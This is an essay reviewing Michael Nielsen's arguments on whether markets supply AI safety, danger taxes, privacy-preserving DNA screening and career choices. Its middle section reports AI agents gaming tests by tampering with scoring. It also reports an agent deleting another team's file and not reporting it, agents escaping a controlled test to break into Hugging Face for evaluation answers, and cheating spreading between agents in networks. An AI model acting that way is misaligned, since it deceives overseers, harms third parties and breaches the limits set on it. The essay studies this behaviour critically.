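Nielsen uses a simple model to explain why so many sincere people have, in his view, concentrated on the wrong thing. Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety, and 1,000 of them happen to have interests that suit AI companies. If the companies hire 300 people, they will choose them from the 1,000. Everyone they employ will then hold commercially convenient views, although only a tenth of the field does, and nobody has to lie or change their mind for this to happen. The other 9,000 will probably struggle for money and time, and newcomers will notice which topics lead to jobs.

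Nielsen invented the numbers, and the model assumes that companies never hire from the 9,000. It shows how a belief could become common in a field without being correct, and why the good intentions of staff are poor evidence about the effects of their work, but it can't show that the belief is wrong. Companies might hire alignment researchers because alignment helps sell their products, and alignment might also be what humanity most needs. Selection could also distort views on Nielsen's side, since people who distrust AI companies are more likely to stay outside them and talk to one another.

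In the 2025 postscript, Nielsen goes further, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic employ many alignment researchers who, he believes, have raised the chance of human extinction or of something about as bad. He calls this a very strong statement and says he has never hoped so desperately to be totally wrong. To support it, he would have to show that these people sped up AI meaningfully, that others wouldn't have done the same work in their place, and that the added danger outweighs their work on keeping systems under control. He makes a plausible case that alignment research as a whole has sped up AI, but he gives no estimate for the other two points, so his claim about many individuals goes well beyond his evidence.

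### Do companies supply even technical safety?

Nielsen's advice to leave alignment to the market depends on companies doing it well. Gray Swan's results on cheating suggest that only some do. Its researchers gave AI agents ordinary tasks and recorded how often they cheated, for example by tampering with the scoring system. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

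GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models that Gray Swan tested. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had some of the highest, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

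The low scores support Nielsen, since they suggest that companies can greatly reduce a fault that annoys their customers. The high scores are harder for him to explain. An agent that fakes its work directly harms the customer using it, so markets should handle this problem well, as they do aircraft crashes. One possible reason they don't is that a crash is obvious, while successful cheating looks like finished work. If so, part of technical alignment is hard to see, as he says non-market safety is, and some companies supply too little of it. Public test results could help by letting customers see the fault before they buy.

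Sometimes the harm falls on someone other than the customer. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Cheating is also more widespread than the best scores suggest. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

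An agent that scores well when tested alone may still cheat once it joins a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. These experiments tested cheating on set tasks, which is far from extinction, but they are direct evidence for Nielsen's claim that a system's safety depends on its surroundings. They also give companies another technical problem to solve, which tests of a single agent can easily miss.

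## What Nielsen recommends and whether it supports optimism

If markets undersupply some kinds of safety, governments could change what markets reward, or they could watch for dangerous acts and stop them. Nielsen discusses both approaches in the third part of the essay. He calls them partial solutions and doesn't claim to have worked out either in detail.

### A tax on danger

Nielsen suggests an AI danger tax, which would make the seller of an AI system pay for the expected harm to third parties, calculated as the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. It is similar to a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which economists have long proposed for activities that harm people outside a transaction. For example, a factory that has to pay for the damage its smoke does has a reason to emit less.

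An invented example (the figures are not Nielsen's) shows why the rate would be hard to set. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion. If each sale of an AI system had a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing it, the tax would be $1,000 per sale. If the chance were 1 in 100 million, the tax would be $10 million. Some businesses would pay the lower tax, but the higher one would end almost all sales. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth.

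Nielsen notes that US administrations have disagreed widely about the harm from a tonne of carbon emissions. The Obama administration put it at roughly $50, the Trump administration at less than $10 and the Biden administration at over $200. Carbon is still easier to price than the risk from artificial superintelligence (ASI), since people can at least measure emissions. For an ASI able to wipe out humanity, Nielsen says the right tax would be essentially unbounded, which amounts to a ban.

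Nielsen admits that careful users would pay for the damage done by reckless ones, as moderate drinkers do under alcohol taxes. But he adds that careful users also help fund more dangerous future systems. He would start with narrower taxes, for example on security vulnerabilities, and wonders whether a randomly chosen jury might adjust the rates periodically. A tax on security flaws looks the most practical, because people can count flaws and estimate their cost. But any tax on sales would miss two groups that worry Nielsen: armed forces that build systems for their own use and developers who give their models away.

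Nielsen also looks briefly at more radical changes. He hopes cryptocurrency developers may find new ways for people to pay for things that benefit everyone. He wonders whether people could change themselves so that they were no more likely to create a dominant recipe for ruin than a worker ant is to kill its queen, though he concedes that this might be worse than the problem.

### Watching without tyranny

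The urban theorist Jane Jacobs argued that city streets are safer when many people can see what happens on them. Nielsen asks whether something similar could prevent catastrophes. Provably beneficial surveillance would have to do so while protecting or strengthening liberal values. He thinks of it as an extension of search warrants and the separation of powers, with cryptography serving some of the functions that courts and constitutions serve now.

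His main example is DNA synthesis. A customer sends a company a list of DNA letters, and the company makes the molecule and mails it back. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who do roughly 80 per cent of this synthesis, voluntarily compare orders with a database of dangerous pathogens and check who their customers are. They also keep records for at least eight years and are not required to encrypt them. The companies can therefore learn a great deal about their customers' plans, and the records could attract spies.

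A collaboration called SecureDNA has built a prototype that deals with part of this problem, and other researchers have proposed extensions. Nielsen describes three ideas:

- **Encrypted checks.** The screening service would receive the order in encrypted form and check it for danger without learning what it was. The company would still need the raw sequence to make the DNA.
- **Sealed records.** Encrypted copies of orders would stay in storage. If a new pandemic agent appeared, investigators could look for a match, and an independent authority could release a key, much as a judge issues a warrant, to identify the buyer.
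- **A private hazard list.** Trusted experts could add dangerous sequences to the list without revealing them to anyone else.

The word "provably" applies to only some of this. Cryptographers can prove, under stated assumptions, that a screening service learns nothing about an order, but not that the hazard list is complete or that the authority holding the key is honest. Sealed records work mainly by making culprits easier to find, which might not deter a cult that expects the world to end.

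Nielsen acknowledges that surveillance and defence carry dangers. People conducting surveillance may not understand what they see. A nineteenth-century general touring the Manhattan Project would have realized that something important was happening, but not what it was. Officials watching somebody who had an ASI's help could be just as confused. Defence also trains experts who may become attackers. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence researcher who had helped to investigate the 2001 anthrax letters, had sent them. The letters killed five people, and Ivins died before he could stand trial. Surveillance also gives whoever runs it power over the people being watched. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) wrote that he expects surveillance to increase risk by default, whereas Bostrom had listed it in 2002 among the technologies that could reduce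 risk.

Many people tell Nielsen that pervasive surveillance inevitably leads to totalitarianism. He replies that their arguments "tautologically do not apply" to provably beneficial surveillance, since a system that ended in tyranny wouldn't be beneficial. This begs the question, because the critics doubt that such a system can exist, and a definition can't settle that. Researchers can reasonably define a goal by what would count as success, as doctors do when they look for a cure, but the definition is no evidence that the goal can be reached. Elsewhere Nielsen treats the matter as open. He calls the proposal "an idea of last resort" and values people's reflexive hostility to it because that hostility helps keep surveillance in check.

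DNA synthesis is also an unusually favourable example, because companies can inspect an order without watching how anybody lives. A recipe for ruin that needed only household materials would offer no such checkpoint, and preventing its use might mean monitoring people in their homes, a problem Nielsen's example doesn't address. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (Brewer, 2022) weighs the costs and benefits of the constant worldwide surveillance that Bostrom suggested might be necessary, and concludes that it isn't a good idea as things stand.

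### Screening rules in late 2026

American policy on DNA screening has changed direction twice since 2024. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and an executive order later made screening a condition of federal research funding. The White House published its framework for this in April 2024. An order of 5 May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to a web page from the US health department's preparedness agency (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In GEN's *Open Letter* of June 2026, life scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

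A policy the United States issued on 5 November 2026 will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders. The government will phase the policy in over 340 days.

Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the move from voluntary to verified screening was real progress, though he doubted that the agency responsible for it would get enough money. Kevin Esvelt said the policy would make misuse harder but covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it applies only in the United States, and argued for spending more on vaccines and hospital preparedness as well. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, argues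 in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could use an existing text to extend the rules to everyone else.

Other countries may follow. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Nielsen's figure of 80 per cent is the share of DNA synthesis that consortium members do, not the share of companies, so it doesn't show that suppliers have already reached this goal.

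The new policy makes part of the voluntary arrangement in Nielsen's example mandatory. But the reported requirements about who buys DNA and what they order don't settle who can read the records afterwards, and his hopes for liberal values depend on that.

### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a similar programme called d/acc. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that help them protect themselves without relying on a powerful central authority. He thinks free government does best where defence is easy, and gives Switzerland as an example.

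In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) admired Buterin's proposal but called it only "a good start". Buterin hadn't explained how to make safety more profitable, which Nielsen's danger tax is meant to do. Better defences also don't stop anyone from discovering a recipe for ruin, and Nielsen thought ignorance might be the only sensible protection against one.

This objection applies to Nielsen's own remedies too. A danger tax might slow discovery, but DNA screening blocks only one way of using what people already know. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Nielsen suggests it would be easier to discourage whole paths of research than to forbid single discoveries, but he doesn't say which paths or who would decide.

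Buterin's experience is also discouraging for anyone who hopes to penalize harm through new markets. Gitcoin Grants, a scheme for funding public projects, let people direct money towards projects they liked. Buterin proposed also letting them pay to reduce a project's funding, and Nielsen quotes his report that "lots of people hated it".

### Two worlds

These remedies don't settle whether anyone should build ASI. Nielsen describes two broad choices. In the posthuman world, people live alongside many new kinds of mind and gradually hand over much of their power to them, including the job of supplying safety. In the precautionary world, people radically slow ASI, synthetic biology and other destabilizing technologies while trying to preserve freedom and abundance. He compares humanity to a motorcyclist approaching a chasm, who would normally brake but may have to jump if the bike is going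 too fast.

Nielsen thinks that the posthuman and precautionary worlds are both dangerous. He would choose the posthuman world if he were confident that the organizations building it put non-market safety first, but he isn't. The comparison is lopsided, because he describes the wonders of the posthuman world at length and admits that he has said far too little about the precautionary one. He also leaves open whether the precautionary world would stagnate and then collapse.

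Nielsen avoids a firm choice between a precautionary world and a posthuman one by arguing that many of the best short-term actions are the same for both. That holds for DNA screening and probably for a danger tax, but not for continuing to build more powerful AI, which makes the precautionary world harder to reach. The posthuman world would depend heavily on technical alignment, because people would be trusting machines with their safety, yet Nielsen wants to leave most alignment work to the market.

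Nielsen thinks people also need better hyper-entities to work towards, just as many in San Francisco already work towards AGI. He proposes a Vision Prize to encourage good ones and an anti-prize for the most damaging inventions. The anti-prize would be named after Thomas Midgley, who developed leaded petrol and CFCs.

### Where to work

Nielsen's clearest advice is to work on non-market safety, and not to join an organization building AGI unless it is already making major sacrifices for that kind of safety. A promise to do the right thing later isn't enough, because it is easy to make. In 2024 he doubted that any leading company qualified. He complained that OpenAI had abandoned its early commitments to be open, not-for-profit and subject to a board that put humanity above profit, and that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to focus on research instead of products that drive the market.

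Nielsen's essay was published two years before the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, of 5 December 2026, but his test is easy to apply to it. The companies said that they had restricted access to their findings about weaknesses in cryptography and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause in the research. Restricting access is some sacrifice, since a company that holds back a striking result gives up some publicity and scientific credit. But it is hard to call it a major one, because secrecy also protects the companies from blame and keeps valuable knowledge in their hands. A pause would have been a clearer sacrifice, since it could have let a rival overtake them.

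Still, Nielsen's test measures what a company gives up, which may differ from how much safety it provides. A company may give up a lot without protecting anyone, or prevent a disaster with a precaution that requires little sacrifice.

In 2025 Nielsen proposed a different test for individuals. They should ask whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful, or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. He thinks building capacity elsewhere is nearly always the better contribution. He adds that even danger taxes and surveillance would have to decentralize power to work.

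This test is easier to use because it doesn't require anyone to judge a company's sincerity. But some work, such as testing a company's models from outside, may both make the models easier to sell and give governments better information about them. Nielsen also admits that as AI supplies more of the world's ingenuity, people working on defence and governance will have to use it, which will strengthen AI companies. He struggles with this problem in his own work and asks readers for ideas.

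### Survivors and bridges

Nielsen thinks this is enough for optimism, although he sees no guaranteed solution. He argues that there is often "hubris in pessimism", because people who don't know of a solution easily conclude that none exists. He grew up hearing that acid rain, the ozone hole or nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people, and noticed in his twenties that many such predictions hadn't come true. He says that very few people had foreseen how many of these problems would be solved.

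This is a good argument against being certain of doom, but it doesn't show that a solution is likely. Optimists can make the reverse mistake of concluding that no disaster is coming because they don't know of one. Nielsen comes close to saying this when he accuses accels and decels of opposite failures of imagination.

Past success is also harder to interpret when failure would have killed everyone, because anyone who reviews the record will find that humanity survived, whether the danger was small or people were lucky. This matters little for the ozone hole, because failure would have left plenty of people alive to record it. The ozone treaties are therefore real evidence that countries can cooperate against a danger they understand, but much weaker evidence about a threat that allows no second attempt.

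Nielsen ends with a story from the physicist Richard Feynman, who came back from the Manhattan Project convinced that building anything new was useless. When he saw people building a bridge, he thought they were crazy, but almost forty years later he was glad they had gone ahead. Yet in a footnote Nielsen rejects the idea that 79 years since the first nuclear test is an impressive time for a species to survive. By that reasoning, the almost forty years in Feynman's story give even less reason for optimism.

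A calculation supports the footnote. If nuclear war had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the world would have had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding it for the 81 years after 1945, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of avoiding it for a thousand years. In *Which Future?* Nielsen credits two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, with each stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange. He says that people who think the threat is over are "confusing a lacuna for a cessation".

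Feynman's story works better as advice than as evidence. A nuclear war would have made the bridge useless, but without one people would be glad to have it, so building it could make sense even to someone who thought war quite likely. The story supports optimism in the sense of resolving to act, even without expecting success. But it doesn't justify building everything, because work on ASI may help cause the disaster people fear, whereas a bridge doesn't make nuclear war more likely.

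People who resolve to act also need something useful to do. Nielsen suggests useful actions against engineered pathogens, and perhaps against software flaws. Against a dominant recipe for ruin, he can offer only the hope that people won't discover it or that they will invent a form of surveillance nobody yet knows how to build.

### What changed by 2026

In *Which Future?* Nielsen keeps the discussion of surveillance and the argument about hubris, but drops the danger tax and the choice between two worlds. He says nobody is close to having a grand programme for increasing the supply of safety. The blogger Nottingham praised the talk's "refreshing realism about the benefits of surveillance" but noted that Nielsen doesn't set out a range of possible futures to choose from.

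Nielsen's case for surveillance is now more persuasive than his earlier tautology, because it compares his proposal with the surveillance people are likely to get anyway. He argues that societies are already sliding into surveillance in response to crises, often under systems designed by law enforcement, so people need principles for building better ones. He wants the technology itself to enforce humane values, because a system that relies on trusted authorities has a single point of failure. But he still says that current understanding isn't good enough to build such a system.

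Nielsen also expects that serious AI disasters in the next decade or two would change what is politically realistic, and wants ideas to be ready when that happens. This is a sensible reason to work on unpopular proposals, but it holds only if the first disaster is small enough to learn from.

Nielsen now discusses careers through the examples of two physicists. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once it was clear the Nazis were no longer pursuing a bomb, and later co-founded the Pugwash conferences, which helped bring about nuclear treaties. John Wheeler, whose brother died fighting in Italy in 1944, regretted that the project hadn't produced the bomb sooner, and went on to work on the hydrogen bomb. Nielsen sides with Rotblat, though he isn't completely certain.

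Rotblat's life fits the 2025 test well, because his resignation didn't stop the bomb, while the institution he helped build elsewhere made a difference. But nearly two decades passed between his departure in 1944 and the first nuclear test ban treaty in 1963, and Nielsen guessed in 2024 that ASI might be only one decade away.
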